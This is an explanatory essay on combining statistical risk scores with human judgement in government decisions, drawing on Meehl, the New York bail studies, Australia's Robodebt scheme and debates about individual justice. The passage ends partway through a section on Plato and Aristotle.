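# Combining statistical prediction with judgement of the individual case in automated government decisions

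## How a statistical rule decides a case, and what it can miss

Governments use computer programs to help decide whom to detain, investigate, pay or house. In the United States, judges see risk scores when they decide on pretrial release, sentences and parole. Welfare agencies use software to determine who qualifies for benefits, some police forces use crime predictions to help choose where to patrol, and child-welfare services use models when they screen reports about families. These programs apply to one person the patterns an agency has found, or the rules it has set, for many people. Supporters value them for accuracy and consistency. Critics object that they turn the moral question of how the state ought to treat this person into the efficient pursuit of a preset target.

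*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, distinguishes three kinds of automation: software that applies rules policymakers have already written, software that learns to imitate past human judgements (such as an essay-marking program), and software that searches data for patterns that predict some outcome and bases decisions on the predictions. Most of the debate concerns prediction, though a simple coded rule can do just as much damage.

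### From recorded facts to a decision

A score is a number that a statistical model computes from recorded facts to predict an outcome for a person. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial, is a fairly simple example with nine factors. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that the weights on those factors appear to come from logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from past cases. The developers rounded the weights to whole numbers to make scoring easier. Most tools in use are similarly old-fashioned, and the review found only one working example of more advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

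These tools predict better than chance, but their predictions are far from certain. One common measure is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person who went on to have the bad outcome than to a randomly chosen person who did not. For six pretrial tools, this probability ranged from 64% to 73%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

To decide cases with a score, someone must set a threshold, the score at which a different action follows. Setting it means choosing which errors to accept. Suppose that a model gives 100 defendants a 35% risk of reoffending, and that its probabilities are accurate on average. About 35 of them would reoffend if released and about 65 would not, but their scores are identical. If the threshold is 30%, the court detains all 100, about 65 of them needlessly, and if it is 40%, the court releases them all and about 35 reoffend. A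 better model could distinguish between some of these people, but someone would still have to decide how many needless detentions are acceptable to prevent one crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore treat the choice of threshold as a normative matter, and they raise the possibility of a lower one for violent crime.

The same review offers a compact way to compare the machine with the official. Write X for the recorded facts, such as age, charges and criminal history. Write U for the unrecorded facts, which a human can learn but the model does not receive. Write ε for noise, the unwanted variation that irrelevant cues, mood or the accident of which official decides bring into human decisions. Then:

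machine's prediction = f(X)

human's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

Here f and g stand for the two ways of turning information into a prediction. The review's examples of U are an expression of remorse and a gang tattoo, and its examples of the noise ε include demeanour and fatigue. Remorse and demeanour can be hard to tell apart. A judge who feels sure that a defendant is sorry may have noticed something the file lacks, or may have responded to a good suit and a steady voice, and the two probably feel the same to the judge. Much of the disagreement about human review, meaning a person's examination of an algorithm's output before or after it takes effect on someone, is about whether U improves g's predictions more than ε worsens them.

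Both lines in the notation predict the same outcome, so they can omit facts that matter to the decision but not to the forecast. Judges also weigh matters such as deterrence and retribution, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge. Two defendants might have the same record and the same true risk, but one might be the only carer of a small child. Detention would do far more harm in that household, but the child doesn't affect the score. This report uses "moral particularity" to mean the features of a person's situation that bear on what is right in that case and that a general rule may miss. Even a perfect forecast of reoffending would leave them out. Under the ideal of individual justice, people have a claim to have these features considered. Whether they do is a philosophical question that we can't settle by measuring the forecast's accuracy.

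Sometimes the omission is much cruder. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an American state that used software to work out which sick and disabled people should get a paid caregiver. One field on the form concerned foot problems. After visiting one person, an assessor entered that there were none, because the person was an amputee. Meeting the person did not prevent the omission, because the form had no place to record the amputation the assessor could see.

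### Means, ends and calculation

Critics describe this narrowing in terms that go back to the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920). EBSCO's *Weber and rational society*, an encyclopaedia entry, contrasts value rationality with purposive rationality, which most writers now call instrumental. A person acts from value rationality when they do something because they believe it is right in itself, whatever the consequences. A person reasoning instrumentally takes the goal as given and asks only which means reach it most efficiently. (Weber's own concept was a little wider, since it allowed for weighing one goal against another.) An agency reasons instrumentally when it asks which files will yield the most recovered money per hour of staff time, but not when it asks whether it should pursue poor people over five-year-old discrepancies at all.

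Weber drew a second contrast, between formal and substantive justice, which readers often confuse with the first. Formal justice applies general rules in the same way to everyone who meets the same legal description. Substantive justice takes account of ethical, political or welfare considerations, including how the outcome will affect the parties. The two contrasts divide cases differently. One official may follow the formal rule because they believe equal treatment is right in itself, which is value rationality, while another may depart from the rule to meet a quota.

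Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, summarise Weber's ideal type of public service as hierarchical, professional, rule-bound and impersonal. Weber compared it to a machine long before it used computers. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) places AI within what Weber called rationalisation, the long replacement of traditional beliefs by rules built on logic and efficiency, and cites work that finds strong traces of Weber's bureaucracy in today's data systems. If that is right, critics cannot blame impersonality on computers alone. But the machine comparison never quite fitted the officials. Weber's ideal civil servant carries out an order as though it matched their own convictions, which presupposes that they have some, and *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues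 that bureaucracy depends on officials being moral agents even when its purpose is to execute legislation faithfully.

Later writers criticised what Weber had diagnosed. Max Horkheimer, a leading Frankfurt School social theorist, argued in *Eclipse of Reason* (1947) that modern thought had reduced reason to finding means to ends and could no longer judge the ends themselves. Jürgen Habermas, of the school's next generation, warned in the 1960s that governments were treating questions about how people want to live together as technical problems for experts, which removed those questions from public discussion. *Disenchanting Trust* (Zou, 2021) applies this line of criticism to China's Social Credit System, at the time a collection of national and local pilots for rating economic and social behaviour. Zou argues that a rating removes the moral and relational side of trust, because behaving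 well to get a good rating is compliance and does not make a person trustworthy.

Writing in 1971 about the Pentagon Papers, the leaked history of American decision-making in Vietnam, Hannah Arendt complained that officials had calculated when they should have judged, attaching percentages to risks and returns as if human affairs followed laws like those of physics. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum took up the contrast in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), subtitled *From Judgment to Calculation*. A calculation follows a procedure that fixes each step in advance, and in the tradition Arendt drew on, people need judgement when no such procedure exists. Immanuel Kant had argued that rules cannot remove this need, because someone must see that a case falls under a rule to apply it, and a further rule for seeing this would itself need applying.

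A recent reply accepts that judgement and calculation differ deeply, but argues that one therefore cannot replace the other, and that every calculation still depends on human judgement for its meaning and purpose. The 35% in the example above means something only because people decided what to predict, which records to learn from and where to set the threshold. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) points out that in child welfare, law and policy limit the choices of caseworkers and algorithms alike and even define the outcome of interest. When American policymakers widened the duty to report suspected abuse, they increased the number of referrals and broadened what counted as abuse or neglect, which also changed what a model would be predicting.

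The reply seems correct but incomplete, and it shifts Weizenbaum's worry more than it removes it. An automated decision does contain real judgement, but somebody made that judgement months or years earlier, about a class of people, without seeing the person it now applies to.

### Rules against discretion

Frontline officials do see that person. They are the judges, caseworkers, police officers and others who apply public policy to individuals, and their discretion is the authority to choose among lawful outcomes in a particular case. The American political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic account of their work in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). They have more clients than time and instructions too general to settle each case, so they ration their attention and develop routines, which become the policy that the public actually meets. Bernardo Zacka, a political theorist who did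 fieldwork in an anti-poverty agency, described in *When the State Meets the Street* (2017) how this pressure affects officials morally. Some grow indifferent, some devote themselves to a few favoured clients, and some come to suspect every applicant of cheating. Anyone who wants to return decisions to human judgement has to take these effects on officials into account.

Rules are the traditional remedy for subjective and inconsistent decisions, and *When is automated decision making legitimate?* notes that bureaucracy arose partly to curb such decisions. The chapter uses a distinction between two senses of "arbitrary" from the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. A decision can be arbitrary because officials apply the criteria differently from one day or one desk to the next. It can also be arbitrary because there is no good reason for the criteria, as when a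 coach consistently picks a running team by the colour of the runners' shoes. Software removes the inconsistency but still applies a baseless criterion to everyone.

Coding a rule also removes the room for judgement that a written rule usually leaves an official. The agency has to settle in advance every fact that will count, so a person with unforeseen but decisive evidence may have nowhere to enter it. An official can ask what the rule was for and notice when applying it literally defeats that purpose. Some discretion remains without the official, but it moves to the programmer, who has to resolve the vagueness common in policies in order to code them. A choice that used to belong to a caseworker, who met the client and could explain the decision, then passes to someone with no authority to make policy.

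### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on simple averaging. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), from about July 2015 to November 2019 the Department of Human Services compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with income data from the tax office. Recipients had to explain any difference. If they did not explain it adequately, the department divided the tax-office figure evenly across the fortnights of the period, treated the result as their income in each fortnight, and demanded repayment of any benefit that income would have ruled out.

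The scheme used fixed rules rather than a learned score. The Royal Commission that later investigated it observed, in a passage quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, that such rules would stay in place until a human changed them. The scheme still had the structure described above, because it used a recorded total from the tax office in place of the pay in a given fortnight, which took more effort to learn.

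Suppose a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for 13 fortnights while properly receiving benefits. Averaging her annual income of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. Assume for simplicity that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned. She was entitled to the full A$500 while out of work, but the calculation uses the average income of A$1,000, which reduces her entitlement to zero. It therefore produces a debt of 13 × A$500, or A$6,500, equal to all the benefits she received, even though she owes nothing.

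The debt in this example would not have appeared if the employer had given exact dates. The Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), explains that the averaging often ran over whatever period of employment the employer had stated, so the A$26,000 would have fallen on the right 13 fortnights. But employers did not have to be more precise than the financial year, and even correct dates do not help someone whose hours change from week to week. Peter Whiteford, a social-policy scholar who analysed departmental data for the Commission and described the results on Austaxpolicy, found that at most a tenth of recipients with earnings had stable incomes over a year, and fewer than 3% of those on youth payments did, so the average was wrong for nearly everyone to whom the department might apply it.

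Deanna Amato's case shows how the error could go uncorrected even when an official reviewed the file. The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) records the facts both sides accepted in her test case. Amato had worked full-time, then cut back to study, and received a student benefit from April 2012. Her employer had reported A$24,811 for the year, which the department converted into A$949.05 for every fortnight. In February 2018 a compliance officer ran the figures, telephoned her twice without an answer, checked several screens of her record and, within an hour of the second call, concluded that she owed A$2,924.28 plus a penalty. The officer was instructed not to rely on the fortnightly earnings she had reported at the time unless they were verified in a conversation with her. Letters went to an address she had left in 2014, and the department took her tax refund.

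When Amato found out and called in February 2019, another officer did a quality check, found a wrong start date and cut the debt to A$2,504.42, but did not change the averaging. The department used its legal powers to get records from her employer and bank only after she sued. The records showed an overpayment of A$1.48 in one fortnight and underpayments totalling more than A$480 in two others. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), the government then conceded that the averaging, the penalty and the seizure of the refund had all been unlawful.

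Averaging was unlawful because the Social Security Act tied entitlement to a person's actual income in each fortnight, so that people would get help when they needed it. Departmental lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the Act. The 2015 Cabinet proposal left averaging out and falsely said that the way the department assessed income would not change. Before the scheme, officers had examined about 20,000 discrepancies a year by hand, often by contacting the employer. The new measure covered 866,857 discrepancies for its first three financial years, and the government's expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. According to the Federal Court's figures, the Commonwealth unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

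In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia approved a first settlement of A$112 million over the Robodebt scheme. The judge saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of new documents, and in June 2026 the court approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million that covers a claim of misfeasance in public office. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the Commission's central finding that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

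Robodebt's motive can fairly be described as meeting a savings target, with everything else treated as a means to it. The scheme was a poor means, since the government had to refund the money and then pay compensation. The Commission, in a passage quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, called the removal of the human element at the outset a key factor in the harm, but people had handled Amato's file at least twice.

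People who agree that Robodebt was a disgrace can therefore disagree about the remedy. Defenders of rules blame a bad rule, and hold that officials who closely follow a good one will decide cases more accurately and treat people more equally than officials who rely on their own judgement. Others would reserve certain judgements for humans however accurate the calculation becomes, because the person affected is owed a decision by someone who can understand the case and answer for it. Some propose, more modestly, keeping the score for ordinary cases and protecting the exceptions, for instance through a hardship clause, a legal provision that lets an authority depart from a rule when its effect on a person would be disproportionate. Some researchers now want language models to weigh the particulars of a case, because they can read letters and case notes containing details that no form has a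 field for. Advocates of institutional oversight would make the agency justify its algorithm, win public approval for it, and submit it to audit and appeal, rather than rely on the individual reviewer.

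## The case for following the statistical rule and limiting discretion

People who want officials to follow the score closely start from evidence that simple formulas usually predict what a person will do at least as well as trained specialists, though most of us would expect the specialists to do better. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared the two on questions such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole or an applicant will succeed in law school. The formulas were seldom worse and often much better, and most later research has supported his finding.

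### Meehl and the broken leg

Recht (2025) restates the conditions of Meehl's claim in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*: the question has a short list of possible answers, the specialist and the formula receive the same information, and we judge both by their results over many cases. The information could include a clinician's impression of a patient if someone recorded it in a form the formula could use. Meehl was comparing ways of combining facts, and he thought clinical expertise was essential for open-ended questions.

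The earliest study he found came from Illinois in the 1920s, where the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the parole board. Burgess listed 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether a man had held a job, and gave each man one point for every favourable factor. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one reoffended. Of the 25 men with fewer than five points, 19 did. Two prison psychiatrists also made predictions. When they expected a man to keep to his parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 86% for Burgess's method. When they expected a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 51% for his method. Unlike Burgess's method, the psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain". His method was at most slightly more accurate than the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction, but a clerk could apply it.

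Later, larger reviews show the same pattern. In the 136 comparisons that Grove and colleagues collected in 2000, mechanical methods were clearly more accurate than clinicians in 46%, about equally accurate in 48%, and clearly less accurate in fewer than 6%.

In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to applying group statistics to individuals. He argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending, because his own life will determine whether he does. A decade later the epidemiologist Bradford Hill gave the standard reply, that if every patient is unique, a doctor's experience of earlier patients is as useless as the statistician's table. Meehl agreed that cases are unique but was closer to Hill. Hill seems to be right about prediction, because an official who has learned from past cases is also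 generalising, usually from fewer cases than a statistical rule draws on.

Recht offers a mathematical reason why the formulas keep winning. With x again standing for the recorded facts, let y be the outcome, p the prediction and S(p, y) the points a prediction earns. A forecaster's grade over N people is then the average:

S_avg = (1/N) × Σ S(pᵢ, yᵢ)

When people have the same recorded information x, the best policy is to predict the group's most common past outcome for all of them. Suppose that 80 of every 100 parolees with a certain record stay out of trouble. Predicting success for all 100 gives 80 correct answers. A specialist who instead predicts failure for 20 of them, on a hunch unrelated to the outcome, will on average be right about 64 of the successes and 4 of the failures, or 68 in all. Predicting failure for some parolees improves the total only if more than half of those chosen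 fail, and choosing them that accurately requires information that x doesn't contain.

Recht therefore calls the contest rigged, because once everyone agrees to judge by averages, the method built to maximise an average will win, as long as the future resembles the past. A defender of rules can accept this and still favour judging by averages. An agency that decides 100,000 cases is responsible for all of them, and each error counted in the average affects a person.

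Meehl supplied the best-known exception. In his example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the table. The broken leg is an unrecorded fact, the U of the earlier notation. Meehl did not deny that clinicians sometimes notice such facts, but he insisted on keeping count of how their exceptions turn out. In a 1989 article with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, he argued that clinicians left free to depart from the formula find too many exceptions and spoil more of its predictions than they correct. The example is persuasive because anyone can see the plaster and knows how a broken leg affects a trip to the cinema, whereas a judge's feeling that a defendant has changed for the better is much harder to check.

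### Noise as unfairness to the individual

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein make a different argument for rules in *Noise* (2021). They argue that officials disagree with each other, and with themselves on another day, far more than their institutions realise. They describe a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges considered the same 16 hypothetical cases. The judges were unanimous on whether to impose prison in only three. In one fraud case the average term was eight and a half years and the longest was life.

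It is tempting to think that such differences cancel out. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein answer with a standard formula from statistics:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the spread of the judgements around their own average. Suppose the right sentence for an offence is four years, and one judge gives two years while another gives six. The average is right, so the bias is zero, but both sentences are wrong by two years, so the noise is two years and the mean squared error is four. Reducing the noise lowers the mean squared error whatever the bias is.

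Discretion can itself conflict with the ideal of individual justice. If two people in the same position are treated differently because the court rota gave them different judges, the difference has nothing to do with the merits of either case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme variation between judges even though the courts assigned the cases at random. They also cite evidence that a judge who has just decided several cases one way is more likely to decide the next one the other way, a pattern that resembles the gambler's fallacy.

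Judges also don't always weigh as many factors as they think they do. In an experiment by Dhami and Ayton (2001), a rule using only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. An older study found that judges who said they considered many things when setting bail relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. If judges usually exercise discretion this way, replacing it with nine openly weighted factors may give the defendant more consideration.

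Some of this variation reflects differences in judges' values. A lenient judge may think needless detention is worse than a missed court date, and a strict judge may think the opposite, even if both assess the risk correctly. The threshold a defendant faces still depends on which judge is sitting that day. There is also evidence that the differences affect racial groups unequally. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, attribute two-thirds of the gap between white and Black defendants' release rates in New York City to the disparate impact of the release decisions themselves.

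A consistent rule can repeat the same error across many cases, as Robodebt did. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein don't propose to automate every decision, and much of their book is about making human judgement more consistent.

### The New York bail study

Unlike Meehl's specialists, who had the same information as the formula, judges also see and hear the defendant, and this extra information may make up for their noise. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this with bail decisions in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Their data covered arrests between 2008 and 2013, about 758,000 of which led to a decision to release or detain. They trained a model called gradient boosted trees, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it.

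Comparing the model with the judges is hard because we can see whether a released defendant came back to court, but not what a jailed defendant would have done. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the judges' own decisions determine which cases get an outcome, or label. Assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded facts could make the algorithm look better than it is. If judges jail people partly because of something they noticed in the courtroom, the jailed defendants may have been more dangerous than released defendants with the same recorded facts.

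Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed court if released. Kleinberg and colleagues got round part of this problem by using the way New York assigned cases. Which judge a defendant faced depended more or less on chance, and some judges were much more lenient than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lenient and a strict judge each see 100 defendants, and that the two groups are alike because chance divided them. The lenient judge releases 80, of whom 12 miss court, and the strict judge releases 70, of whom 10 miss court. The algorithm then picks the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 80, and these are counted as jailed. If four of those 10 had missed court, 70 releases remain, of whom eight missed court. The algorithm has matched the strict judge's jailing rate with two fewer people missing court, and the comparison uses only the recorded outcomes of defendants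 who were released.

This method can test a policy of jailing more people than a lenient judge did. Testing a policy that releases people whom even the most lenient judges jailed requires assumptions about how those people would have behaved. The researchers therefore ran their simulations under several assumptions, including some in which facts known to the judges but missing from the data mattered.

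In one policy simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. A city could choose either gain or something in between, but not both in full. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, which is less serious than the word suggests. However, the researchers found reductions in every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve the gains while reducing racial disparities.

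The judges' errors followed a pattern. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges released risky and very risky defendants at similar rates. Stricter judges drew their extra detainees from across the whole range of risk, rather than adding only the next-riskiest people. Judges also gave the current charge too much weight, releasing high-risk people charged with something minor and jailing low-risk people charged with something serious. Even the decisions of a model trained to predict what the judges would do reduced crime more than the judges' own. Such a model leaves out most of the judges' day-to-day inconsistency, along with whatever only they could see. In New York, removing the inconsistency seems to have helped more than losing that information hurt.

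### How many judges make mistakes

An average over all judges could hide many good ones. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test for individual decision makers. It checks whether any preferences within a stated range, combined with any private information, could make a judge's decisions consistent with accurate beliefs about risk. Suppose that 40% of the people a judge releases from one group miss court, while at most 20% of those the same judge jails from another group would have missed court if released. If the judge has no reason other than risk to treat the groups differently, no single risk threshold can justify both decisions, whatever the judge learned in the courtroom.

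In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) applied the test to the city's 25 busiest judges, each of whom had heard at least 5,000 cases. After correcting for running many tests at once, they found that between 20% and 32% of the judges failed, depending on which characteristics they allowed the judges to care about directly. Without the correction, about half failed. "At least 20%" is therefore a cautious figure, though most of the judges passed the corrected test.

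The judges who failed the test underreacted to differences in risk. Their clearest errors all concerned defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk, and none failed when the researchers tested only the defendants in between. Rambachan and Ludwig compared the worst plausible result of a statistical rule with that of these judges' decisions. The rule did better for most of the values they placed on avoiding a needless detention, but across a middle band of values it made no improvement or did worse. The data predate New York's 2019 bail reform, which changed when judges could set bail.

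### A right to a good machine decision

Even if the rule is more accurate, a person might be entitled to refuse it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated processing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq concluded that no principle justifies a general right of this kind.

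Huq considered accuracy, the person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the reasoning behind the decision, and the wider effects of automation on society. He treats the complaint that a machine judges people by group data as a question about the quality of the reasoning, and examines it with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because of that frequency, while a friend who walks past believes it because she sees it. If the screen turns out not to have been blue, the owner was merely unlucky, but something must have gone wrong with the friend's eyesight, because her belief depended on what the screen was showing at the time.

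Huq accepts that this matters for blame. If the state punished people because most people like them are guilty, they would gain nothing by staying innocent, so the punishment would not deter. But he argues that bail and parole decisions are forecasts, and that governments already rely on population figures when they require seat belts or vaccinations. He adds that a machine can receive individual evidence, and that people often judge by generalisation.

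Huq suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the tool must not depend on flawed training data and must meet common standards of performance. Huq would add requirements of due process, privacy and equality, which he leaves for later work. His standard is therefore broader than statistical calibration, which holds when about 10% of the people given a 10% risk go on to have the outcome. One of his examples is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because of an error in an automated background check. One conscientious person found the mistake. Huq's right would let the next applicant challenge the check itself, whereas a right to a human decision would give her another official, who might not be conscientious.

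The right still offers rather little protection in practice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few validation studies of criminal-risk tools report calibration even in the statistical sense, so a defendant who wanted to enforce the right would often lack the evidence. Huq also excludes from automation decisions with no measurable outcome to predict and decisions with an ethical component. The second exclusion could leave the proposal with no decisions to cover, because every decision to lock someone up has an ethical component.

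### Making the moral choices in advance

Defenders of rules reply that the ethical choices can be made before the rule is applied. A legislature or agency can publicly debate the target, the inputs and the threshold, and settle them once for everyone. Officials with discretion still make these choices. If one judge detains people at a 20% risk and another waits for 50%, both have set a threshold, but neither has had to announce it, and a defendant cannot object to an unstated threshold.

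New York City stated its aims when it redesigned its pretrial release assessment. According to ideas42's *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* (2021), the new tool was meant to keep court appearance rates high, minimise detention and reduce racial disparities. A resident who disagrees with these priorities can therefore see what to challenge.

The choice of inputs can be just as contentious. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research showing that a model may overestimate women's risk if it leaves out sex, as most people would at first want it to. Some women would then be detained unnecessarily. Definitions of fairness also conflict. If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect model generally cannot give "high risk" the same meaning in both groups and also have the same error rates in both. Someone has to decide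 which kind of equality matters more, and it seems better to decide this openly than to let the answer emerge from thousands of separate hearings.

A rule can take account of morally relevant circumstances in the same way, but only those the rule-makers have thought of in advance. If being the only carer of a small child ought to count in a defendant's favour, the rule can set a higher threshold for every sole carer, including those whose lawyer forgets to mention it or whose judge is in a bad mood.

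### What the target leaves out

Suppose a judge releases a risky defendant out of concern for a child. A researcher who does not consider this reason, and compares the decision only with the defendant's predicted risk, will record a mistake. Economists call this the omitted-payoff problem. The decision maker cares about something that the algorithm's target omits, so a decision that looks like a bad prediction may be a sensible way to pursue another aim.

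Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly for this reason. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the law required the judges in the sample to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, which leaves less room for other aims than sentencing does. The researchers checked separately for effects on violent crime and racial disparities, and their results held after allowing for the possibility that judges favoured defendants with jobs or spouses. These checks make it unlikely that hidden aims explain the whole gap, although they cover only the aims that the researchers thought to check.

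Rambachan and Ludwig's test assumes that unrecorded facts affect a judge's estimate of a person's risk but not how reluctant the judge is to detain them. They give family circumstances as an example of what could break this assumption. A child's sole carer without childcare may be more likely to miss a court date, but jailing her also does more harm. A judge who released such people to avoid that harm could fail the test while predicting risk well. There would have to be many such carers to produce the pattern in the New York data, but the method cannot distinguish mercy from a prediction error in any single case.

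The target can also be a poor measure of what it is supposed to represent. Many tools predict rearrest because nobody can observe crime directly, but many crimes never reach the police, and arrests depend on how many officers work in a neighbourhood as well as on what its residents do. Courts record missed appearances more reliably, which favours the New York study, although a person may miss court because of a lost letter or a shift at work. Defenders of rules can answer that a bad target is easier to find and correct than a bad habit shared by hundreds of judges. This is true if someone checks the target and the agency is willing to change it even when the existing one suits the agency.

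### Whether anyone follows the rule

The New York gains also come from simulations that replace the judge's decision with the algorithm's. Rambachan and Ludwig call following a tool "with 100% fidelity" a thought exercise, since judges will in practice make the final decision. In Hell Gate's interview *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention*, Joanna Weill of the Data Collaborative for Justice described a study that found judges were more likely to ignore the tool's release recommendations when the defendant was Black. A tool meant to reduce racial disparities could therefore leave them in place if judges ignore it selectively. The first randomised trial of a pretrial score in real courts found no significant difference in judges' error rates.

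A supporter of rules can argue from all this that if judges throw away the algorithm's gains by overriding it, they should lose the power to override it. But the simulated algorithm was a purpose-built model, while most courts use simpler tools, and research on the Public Safety Assessment found that it would have imposed cash bail needlessly more often than judges working alone. Some judges also do better than the algorithm's recommendations, and a binding rule would prevent them from doing so. A fully binding score would also face legal limits under *Loomis* in Wisconsin and, for many decisions outside criminal justice, under Article 22 in Europe.

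The evidence better supports using the statistical rule only where judges make systematic mistakes. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of Rambachan's results, this improves on the judges' decisions, while the case for using the rule everywhere depends on how much weight a policymaker gives each kind of error. A court could therefore bind its judges to the rule at the two ends of the risk scale and leave them their discretion in the middle. That would have prevented many of the errors in the New York data, but it would also compel a judge to detain the sole carer whose score fell in the top fifth.

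## The case for reserving judgement of the individual to humans

Some critics think a binding rule would remain inadequate however many clauses a legislature added for unforeseen cases, such as that of the sole carer. Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice. Solove and Matsumi (2024) doubt two arguments for using algorithms in decisions about people: the "Awful Human Argument", that people often decide badly and machines can do better, and the "Better Together Argument", that machines improve human decisions. They object that bringing in an algorithm changes the nature of the decision itself.

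### Individual justice and its neighbours

Under individual justice, an official assesses each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) distinguishes this from similar-sounding ideals.

Consistency means treating like cases alike. Almost any program does this, including Robodebt, because the same inputs produce the same output. But consistency alone doesn't determine which similarities matter. Suppose two applicants have the same exam score, but one sat the exam in a second language and so probably has more ability or worked harder. Whether their cases are alike depends on whether only the score counts, and deciding that requires a further view about equality. Luck egalitarians, for example, hold that nobody should be worse off because of bad luck, as opposed to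 their own choices, so they would take the language into account.

Computer scientists have tried to capture some of this in a measure they call individual fairness. Policymakers define how similar any two people are for the task at hand, and the model must then give similar people the same outcome. Binns imagines a college that decides that adversity lowers group A applicants' admissions test scores by an average of 100 points. The college can then treat a group A applicant with 1500 points as equal to a group B applicant with 1600. Despite the measure's name, this adjustment ignores individual circumstances, so a group A applicant who had private tutors and a quiet house gets the same 100 points as everyone else in the group.

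The argument for human judgement starts from the fact that a model describes each person by a fixed list of features. Two people with the same features get the same output, based on what happened to earlier people who had them. Adding features makes the groups of people who share them smaller, but the model still treats each person as a member of a group. To assess someone individually, a decision maker must be able to consider information that nobody listed in advance and reason about it in ways that nobody programmed. Binns concludes that individual justice is incompatible with treating a case as a "decision problem", computer scientists' term for a yes-or-no question with a limited range of possible inputs. A human who reviews the output can ask a question that isn't on the form, or accept a mitigating circumstance that the model cannot consider.

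The argument works against any score with fixed inputs. Concluding that only humans can judge the individual case also requires assuming that software cannot take in unlisted information. That assumption was safer in 2022 than it is now that language models can read an applicant's letter. The conclusion also assumes that humans are free to consider such information, but the assessor who recorded no foot problems for an amputee was working from a fixed list.

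Individual justice can also upset fairness between groups. Binns warns that people may receive unequal amounts of it when humans apply their judgement unevenly. As an invented example, suppose an agency sends applicants near the threshold to an official for a hearing and lets software decide the rest. If 300 of 1,000 applicants from one district fall near the threshold, and only 100 of 1,000 from another, people in the first district are three times as likely to get a hearing. If officials make an exception in one hearing in ten, the first district gets 30 exceptions and the second gets ten, even if equally many people in each district had a good reason for one. Hearing everybody would remove that inequality but be very expensive, and officials might still find some people's troubles easier to understand or believe than others'.

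### From Aristotle's equity to German law

*Can Stereotyping and Profiling Ever Be Good Things* (Herrington, 2004) traces the dispute between general rules and particular cases back to Plato and Aristotle. A speaker in Plato's *Statesman* compares law to a stubborn man who lets nobody question his orders, even when new circumstances have made an alternative better. But the same speaker recommends keeping to the laws when there is no truly wise ruler, which is close to the modern case for following a statistical score.

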